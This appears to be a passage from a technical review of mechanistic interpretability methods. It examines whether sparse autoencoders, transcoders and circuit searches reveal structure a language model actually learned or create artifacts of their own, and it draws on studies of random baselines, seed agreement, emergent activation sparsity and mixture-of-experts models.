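The six-part circuit gives its prediction a higher probability than the model it is meant to explain does, which is itself a warning sign. Random ablations wouldn't have exposed the problem, since they raised the probability to 0.969. On the task of closing an angle bracket, the ordinary search kept 14 parts, while the adversarial search kept 158.

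The six parts of the small circuit correspond closely to the two strongest pathways in the larger one, one carrying the femaleness of "princess" and the other responding to the verb "lost". They still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they leave out much of the remaining computation, including whatever holds back competing predictions. A six-part circuit may therefore be a useful summary of the main pathways, but it isn't evidence that the model needs only six parts.

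The larger counts also depend on the method, because a stronger adversary finds more failures. The predictions of the whole-model decomposition diverged from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and by 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can combine harmless interference from unused parts until it changes the output. They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest basing it on the ablations researchers realistically expect to perform.

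### Cross-layer transcoders

Sparsity pressure can also distort a circuit when researchers replace a model's parts instead of removing them. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer with a wider one in which few units are active (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*). Unlike an SAE, it predicts the layer's output from its input, so it is also a hypothesis about how the layer computes.

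That claim can be false even for one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. Normally they learned the correct mechanism, with one latent for each input's positive values and another for its negative values. Olah then repeated one data point that had three inputs equal to 1 and the rest at zero. With enough repetition, a new latent appeared that detected that exact point and produced the whole output for it. The transcoder then needed one active latent for that point instead of three, but the original layer has no such mechanism. The new latent appeared only with both repetition and a sparsity penalty. Training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small input changes largely removed it.

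In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This is meant to avoid listing the same feature several times when successive layers reinforce it, but a latent that writes several layers ahead can also skip the steps in between.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a handmade network that has four inputs, each 1 or −1. The network outputs "true" if a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer test the two differences:

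e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

A second-layer neuron then computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both differences are present and 0 otherwise.

The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Four of its first-layer latents each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the statement true, and wrote the final answer directly. Four others activated when a pair of inputs matched. The circuit therefore shows two parallel one-step computations, one from the inputs to the intermediate values and one from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on the intermediate values, and switching off the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered this two-step computation.

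The paper attributes the problem to how the penalty is calculated. If the penalty only counts active latents, an active latent can write to another layer without increasing it. Some versions also penalize the length of a latent's combined output weights, but one latent writing to four layers, with output weights of length 1 in each, then adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, compared with 4 for a separate latent in each layer.

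The toy result is better evidence that training can find such a shortcut than that the penalty favours this particular one. Averaged over the 16 possible inputs, the transcoder had about 2 active latents, while a faithful description using the network's own neurons would have 1.25 active units. A lookup table with one latent for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron fires would average only 0.75, so a penalty that only counted active latents would favour that shortcut over the one training found.

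Some readers questioned whether the error matters if the outputs are right. One commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it causes wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than 1 and −1. Georg Lange, one of the paper's authors, considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct outputs. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and an explanation of one would be wrong for the other. This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model works through a problem or recalls the answer, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers.

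The evidence from real language models is more tentative. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2, a small Google model, predicts the word "sell" in a passage from a common software licence. The cross-layer transcoder suggested simple memorisation, while the per-layer ones also showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs.

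These verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This suggests the model represents something general about verb forms, but the true circuit is unknown, so the per-layer version could also be wrong. The paper proposes a separate penalty for each layer a latent writes to. One commenter who tried a similar change on Qwen 3, an open-weight model, saw little difference in how active latents were distributed across layers.

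## Sparse dictionaries fitted to a finished model

Fitting an SAE to a finished model does not change the model's weights, so any artifact must come from the measurement. It is hard to tell whether the model learned the directions the SAE returns, or whether an SAE would return equally readable directions for almost any network.

### How language models grade latents

A large SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers grade them with the kind of automated test used in the Sparse Transformer study. One language model writes a short description of a latent, such as "adverbs that express frequency", and a second model uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new passages.

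In a detection test, the second model identifies which passages contain a token that activates the latent. In a fuzzing test, it predicts whether the tokens highlighted in each passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, the original method, it predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation takes a lot of compute.

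Latents score well on all three tests if their activity is easy to predict from a short description. A latent that is active only on the word "papers" would score almost perfectly, even if the model never used it. Very different SAEs can also get similar scores. Heap and colleagues fitted some very small SAEs, with only four active latents per token, to a Pythia model with a billion parameters. These reconstructed the activations much worse than larger SAEs did, but their latents scored about as well.

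### SAEs on untrained transformers

In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues compared five versions of the Pythia models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs with 32 active latents per token to individual layers and graded 100 latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

| Version | Weights | Vector for each input token | Fuzzing score | Variety of tokens per latent |
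|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High | Grows in later layers |
| Randomised except for token vectors | Random | Learned | Often similar | Low |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random but fixed | Often similar | Low |
| Before training | Initial values | Initial values | Often similar | Low |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers at every occurrence | Near chance | High throughout |

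The two randomised versions kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. This matters because the scale of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. The random models scored lower than the trained ones at the smallest size, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The last column is based on the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation. H is 0 if one token accounts for all of it, and about 2.1 if eight tokens contribute equally. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low.

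For example, one latent in layer 28 of a randomised model responds to the token "lat", and its strongest examples include the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, the word "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Another responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The describing model summarised this latent as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Someone who read only that description would think the random network had learned an abstract concept.

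Individual latents differed in a way the average score doesn't show. In random models, latents that responded to more varied tokens were usually harder to describe. Trained models also had latents that responded to many different tokens but still fitted a simple description, which makes them better candidates for something the model learned.

### What a random network passes on

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure that is already in language. For a single matrix, this follows directly. If the inputs are x = Dz, with sparse codes z and a dictionary D, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

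Wx = (WD)z

The dictionary has changed, but the codes are the same. A transformer also has nonlinear steps and mixes information between tokens, but the word "papers" still enters it as the same vector each time. A random network can easily keep enough of that vector for an SAE to find it.

The noise control supports this explanation. It has trained weights but no consistent token vectors, and its latents score near chance. Latents from a model with random weights but consistent vectors score well. Consistent inputs therefore seem to affect the score more than training does. The comparison is imperfect because the noise is also unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

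Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the network, SAEs could describe the structured data much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. Afterwards, the difference was small. The random network seems to have made its outputs fairly sparse whatever the input.

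Heap and colleagues then found that real word vectors were easier to describe sparsely than noise, though by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Passing the word vectors through a random network made them easier still. Random networks therefore appear to add sparsity as well as preserve it, and the paper leaves open which effect matters more. The two effects probably explain different results. Added sparsity could help an SAE reconstruct a random network's activations, but it wouldn't make the latents match words. They can match words only if the network preserves something from the text.

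In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reports that several interpretability researchers consider the result valid but partly due to the grading method. The commenter was also not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of features of the model.

These two possibilities are hard to separate, because representing the structure of text helps a model predict it. Finding the same latent in a trained and a random model doesn't prove that the trained model doesn't use it. A better test uses concepts that the input doesn't display directly. For example, a network given a list of chess moves has to compute from them whether there is now a knight on f3.

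Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and others, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They caution that chess is very different from language. Many concepts in language are rare and closely tied to particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. That difference makes chess a good place to detect learned structure, but we can't use the result to judge how much of a language model's SAE reflects learning.

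Evidence from language is more limited. According to Heap and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and others found in 2023 that automated scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This agrees with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. Large models are unlikely to have learned less than small ones, so the gap more likely narrows because the score becomes less informative as models grow.

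### Recovering known features

Researchers can use artificial data to check an SAE against the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, numbers nobody knows for a real model. They compared each true direction with the nearest latent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

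They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, each of which must reconstruct the data using only its own latents.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs must have settled on worse solutions. A proof that the right dictionary is unique therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

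In a more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

These percentages somewhat overstate the failure, because the features TopK missed were almost absent from the data. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. Missing rare features could still matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, because an SAE can reconstruct nearly everything and have no latent for that behaviour.

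The test also crowds unusually many features into 100 dimensions. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps give each inactive feature a false reading of typical size √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. About 40 inactive features will then have readings of at least 1, the typical reading for an active feature. An SAE's encoder calculates only one weighted sum for each latent, so it would often activate the wrong latents even with the right dictionary.

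*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a less crowded test with more realistic relations between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". A feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.35 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. Even on this test, no design recovered the features perfectly.

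How well an SAE reconstructed the data was again a poor guide to how well it recovered the features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing the data relatively badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. They reconstructed the data well by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

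Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark, with different training settings and a slightly different measure, and Matryoshka had the worst recovery instead of the best. So the 7–9% figure applies to particular training runs, and better-tuned versions of the same designs might do much better. Both studies still found SAEs that reconstructed the data well but had learned the wrong directions.

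### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. The SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on activations from the middle of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

An SAE has decoder directions, which are the columns of D, and separate encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, let the decoder's directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

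Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the three scores don't belong to one baseline. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the fully frozen one. Separating them gives a less striking picture, shown here for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents:

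| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent, and guessing scores 0.5. With tens of thousands of latents, one may fit quite well by luck.

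Causal editing replaces some latent values for one word with those for another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the target fact and always preserves the others. One failed SAE in the study, fitted to Llama 3, explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing.

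The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

v = 0.8r + 0.6f

also has length 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 to the starting point, which satisfies the limit, and 0.6 to the feature. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong match.

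The cosine similarity between a latent and a feature can go a little higher. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to any given feature will have a similarity of about 0.09 to it. Moving that direction as far as the limit allows raises this to about 0.67, just below the 0.7 that studies of random seeds use to count two latents as the same feature. Adding latents together can also raise the similarity. If four latents each have a similarity of 0.6 to the same feature, and their random parts are unrelated, their sum has a similarity of 0.83 to it.

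Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of being within the allowed distance of any starting direction. So a soft-frozen latent will almost certainly never match a feature with a similarity of 1. It could still match one partially, which may be all that editing requires.

Tightening the limit on how far the random directions can move gives some evidence that the learned part matters. When the directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting point, the SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. When the same kind of random directions couldn't move at all, these figures fell to 43% and 0.56, so a small amount of movement accounts for much of the baseline's performance.

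Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of interpretability and probing, because both depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder controls. Korznikov and colleagues trained the encoder freely in both frozen-decoder versions. The frozen-encoder baseline is more relevant here, and it did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

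Even a fixed direction can carry information about the model. For the frozen decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew random directions that were more likely to point where Gemma's activations vary most. When they drew directions uniformly instead, the variance explained fell from 57% to 43%. A frozen encoder also receives activations that Gemma learned to produce. These baselines therefore test what the SAE learned. Heap and colleagues used random transformers to test the effect of training the model itself.

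Across several SAE designs and three model layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with three seeds each. Saying that the baselines match them is therefore too strong. The advantage in reconstruction is also large, whereas Eichhorn and colleagues measured only a small gain over random decorrelation for oriented filters in photographs.

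The gap in interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90, is small but may be real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, graded the same SAE five times with different random seeds and estimated that chance alone would rarely produce differences above about 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues graded 200 latents per SAE in a single run, so this threshold is only a rough guide to their results.

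Chanin also found that SAEs with similar benchmark scores can have learned very different features. On artificial data, probing scores generally rose as SAEs recovered the true features better. But when the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE got more than 99% accuracy on single features, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Other benchmarks were worse, including one that gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

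This supports the main conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues, who say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not SAEs in general. Good scores don't prove that an SAE has found a model's features, and for the same reason, similar scores don't prove that a partly random SAE is as good as a trained one.

### Agreement between seeds

If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, a second SAE with a different random start should find most of them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that saw the same data in the same order. They matched latents one to one between two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

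Two SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, each with about 33,000 latents, shared only 42% of them. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never learn that a latent like the first could exist. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features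 the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the latents that fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth recurred in at most 5%.

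The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30–42%, but the studies measured different things, so there is no single figure for how reproducible SAE features are. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

The unstable latents were individually less important than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often, and switching off four times as many of them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They also responded more to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable latents.

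As a group, the unstable latents occupied a similar part of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane was part of the data, but each run divided it into different directions, much as a dictionary can divide the circle of weekdays or months at different points.

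The type of sparsity pressure also affects agreement. At about the same sparsity, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, compared with about 10% for TopK, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1, which may partly explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that SAE training was robust across two seeds. Switching from TopK to L1 makes the features more repeatable even though the model is unchanged, so some of the agreement comes from the penalty.

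Agreement is still a useful test because it distinguishes trained models from random ones where automated scores may not. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of similarity thresholds, although many latents still got high detection scores. The stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned and are not simply what this kind of SAE finds in any transformer.

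SAEs trained on the random network also recover different structure in different runs, which they shouldn't if they are just recovering the sparse structure of language. The size of the dictionary may explain this. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 16,384 latents can't represent each one separately, and every run may cover or combine them differently. If so, a dictionary with more latents than tokens should be more stable across runs on the random network, and seed agreement would then be less useful for telling the two models apart.

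## Sparsity that appears without any penalty

A sparse description of a network is more likely to be accurate if the network's own neurons already activate sparsely without any penalty. There is then less reason to suspect that the penalty researchers used to find structure also created it. Trained transformers are sparse in the sense that each token activates few of their neurons, but this doesn't establish whether those neurons are interpretable.

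### Lazy neurons

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues counted the active neurons in transformers with ReLU activations, mainly Google's T5 language model and an image classifier called ViT. At the start of training, about half the neurons in an MLP layer are active on any input, because a random weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive. By the end of training, the share had fallen to about 3% in the base version of T5 and 6% in ViT, although the training loss had no term encouraging sparsity.

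Dead neurons don't explain the drop. Every neuron in T5's first layer fired on some of about 410,000 tokens, but 93.5% of the neurons fired on less than a tenth of the tokens. Wider models had more active neurons, but those neurons were a smaller percentage of the total.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the sparsity comes from structure in the data. They trained a ViT with random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. The same was true when they kept the labels but replaced the images with random pixels. In a third test, they trained it on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so it could never memorise them. Its middle layers were denser, with 10–20% of neurons active, but this was still far below the initial 50%.

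Neurons in a network trained on random pixels, which contain no objects or textures, activate almost as sparsely as those in a network trained on photographs. Sparsity that appears without any penalty is therefore not evidence of meaningful features.

The finding helps explain when limiting activations barely reduces accuracy. A ViT that could use only 128 of its 3,072 neurons per layer on each input, or about 4%, classified photographs almost as accurately as an unrestricted one (74.83% against 74.85%). The Sparse Transformer described earlier allowed only 0.1% of its neurons to be active and had to be much wider to compensate.

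### Gated neurons

Most current language models don't use ReLU. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as models that use SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the same input. SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive, but it is exactly zero only at g = 0. Counting zeros therefore reveals almost nothing about SwiGLU neurons. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports on a model with both SwiGLU neurons and neurons that square the output of a ReLU. The squared-ReLU neurons were exactly zero 86% of the time, while the SwiGLU neurons practically never were.

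Researchers test how many weak activations they can remove before a model gets worse. In a comparison model with only SwiGLU neurons, keeping only the strongest half of activations raised the loss from 2.637 to 2.640, and keeping only the strongest fifth raised it to 2.706. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured the largest share of activations they could remove while retaining at least 99% of a model's accuracy. Across the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, that share tended to be higher in larger models, though it varied considerably between tasks.

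Tolerance for pruning is weaker evidence of sparsity than exact zeros are. If activations followed a Gaussian, with no sparse structure, the half with the smallest magnitudes would contain only about 7% of the total squared activation, so removing that half would probably do little harm. Gated neurons multiply two numbers, which makes small values even more common.

### Circuits made of plain neurons

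Arora and colleagues addressed interpretability more directly by measuring how many neurons a behaviour needs. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by its estimated effect on the choice of verb. They estimated this effect in a single backward pass, treating nonlinear steps such as SiLU as fixed multipliers for each sentence. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and mean-ablated the rest. If the right verb scored 4 points above the wrong one in the full model, 0 points above it in the fully ablated model and 3.8 points above it with only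 the circuit intact, the circuit would score 95%. They call this score faithfulness, although it compares only outputs. They also checked that removing the circuit eliminated the gap between the verbs.

In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 200 of about 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from SAE latents needed about as many nodes. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were competitive with SAEs.

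Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP layer's outputs instead of the activations inside it. Each output sums contributions from many neurons, and circuits built from outputs were about 100 times larger than those built from activations. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives the activations preferred axes that the outputs lack.

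This comparison matters for the reveal hypothesis because the extra sparsity must come from something about the neurons themselves. The neurons were not selected using a sparse dictionary, and the search's bias toward small sets applies equally to activations and outputs. However, a layer has fewer outputs than neurons, so randomly rotating the activations and repeating the search would give a cleaner baseline. The comparison also doesn't resolve the problems with circuit search discussed earlier.

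A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% on the same score, an average of 100 incoming connections per neuron. Gao and colleagues' quote-closing circuit has nine connections in total. Ordinary training seems to have produced circuits with few neurons but too many connections to draw on a whiteboard.

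A small circuit also doesn't require monosemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns and to chess notation. On sentences about secretaries and cars, only the first response matters, so the neuron seems to have one role. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

In a second study, Arora and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and changing the activity of any group except "state" changed its top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron switched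 most answers from the capital to the state. This is good causal evidence for a few readable neurons, but the 23 are only 9% of the circuit. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of the latents, which researchers had hoped would improve on neurons, closely matched a single neuron in both the direction they read from and the direction they wrote to, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers, these latents typically accounted for about half or more of all latent activations. In Gemma 3, their share rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

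A transcoder is trained only on a layer's inputs and outputs, with no direct information about the layer's neurons. It still recovers the neurons' directions, which is some of the best evidence that sparsity pressure can reveal existing structure in a language model. Latents that match neurons also recur across random seeds, and in most of the sizes tested they made up the majority of the latents that two transcoders shared. Even transcoders with a million latents shared only about 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

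The evidence for the other latents is much weaker. In top-k transcoders, these latents' reading directions often stayed close to their random starting points, with a median similarity of 0.48. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from the neurons' own directions, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Much of an ordinary transcoder therefore looks like one of several equally good descriptions. This may be less true of JumpReLU transcoders, where most of the latents still in use moved away from their starting points.

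Plain neurons also have limits. Matches are rare in most early layers. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, but they became noticeably harder to interpret when weaker activations were included. For common two-word phrases, the best latent responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder latents combined a few neurons into a cleaner representation of "red". It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

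### Causes inside ordinary training

Li and colleagues explain part of the early drop in activity with a short calculation. Suppose a layer's activations aᵢ produce the output Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is neuron i's output weights, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target y. The slope of the loss with respect to one activation is

vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y)

At the start of training, the output weights are random and unrelated to one another or to y. On average, every term cancels except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive for an active neuron. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce active neurons' activations, and ReLU turns a neuron off once its input becomes negative. In effect, the network first learns to stop adding random numbers to its output. The proof doesn't apply once training has made the output weights depend on the data.

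Adding noise to a network's inputs can also make its activations sparse. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, observed this across many tasks, architectures and activation functions, and attribute it to three terms that the noise implicitly adds to the loss. In networks trained on noisy photographs, the neurons learned receptive fields like those of biological neurons.

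Input noise can act as a sparsity penalty. If each input has independent noise with variance σ², an active ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weights v passes on noise with an average squared size of σ²‖w‖²‖v‖², while an inactive neuron passes on none. If the neurons' outputs don't overlap and the noise is too weak to switch them on or off, each active neuron adds a fixed amount of noise, much as it would add a fixed amount to the loss under an L0 penalty. This would make sparse firing in the brain partly a by-product of coping with noise. Standard language model training doesn't add this kind of noise to its inputs, so the explanation may matter less for language models.

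Weight decay can favour sparsity even though it penalises squared weights. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input weights w have length 1 and its output weights v have length 4. Doubling w and halving v leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged but reduces the sum of squares from 17 to 8. The lowest sum that such rescaling can reach is always 2‖w‖‖v‖, which grows in proportion to the neuron's contribution, not to its square. The total across neurons therefore resembles an L1 penalty, which favours a network that uses few neurons overall, though not necessarily few on each token. The argument applies only partly to gated neurons, because changing the size of g also changes the shape of SiLU's response.

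The optimiser can also favour particular axes. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 4, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, while plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 4. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves straight along it. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam therefore takes a path that depends on the choice of axes. This could align features with single units even where the architecture has no preferred axes, though it doesn't guarantee that a person could interpret them. Li and colleagues also found sparse activations with other optimisers, so the sparsity doesn't depend on Adam.

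### Sparsity constraints adopted for efficiency

Many large models also have explicit sparsity pressure, although their developers added it to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores, which is a top-k rule applied to blocks of neurons.

| Model | Experts active per token | Routed experts inactive |
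|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 94% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10 of 512 | 98% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most open frontier models now have this design. These models are not dense in the sense used here, and it would be wrong to call them "unregularised". Some models also limit individual activations. For example, Szatkowski and colleagues mention that Google's Gemma 3n has layers designed for activation sparsity. Developers of closed models often don't publish these details, so we can't assume that those models are dense.

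Expert routing is a coarser constraint than a limit on individual neurons, because once the router selects an expert, all of that expert's neurons can be active. Szatkowski and colleagues found that experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B tolerate about as much further pruning as the MLP layers of dense models do.

Sparse attention restricts which earlier tokens each token can attend to. A fixed window allows only recent tokens, whatever they contain, while other versions choose a few tokens by score, which is closer to a top-k rule. Both reduce the number of routes information can take. Draye and colleagues found that their penalty on attention connections reorganised a model's computation, so limits adopted for speed might do so too. It is an open question whether such limits also make attention heads easier to interpret.

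### Whether experts are easier to interpret

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that small MoE autoencoders trained on artificial data were more monosemantic than dense networks at a similar loss. It leaves open whether this holds for large transformers.

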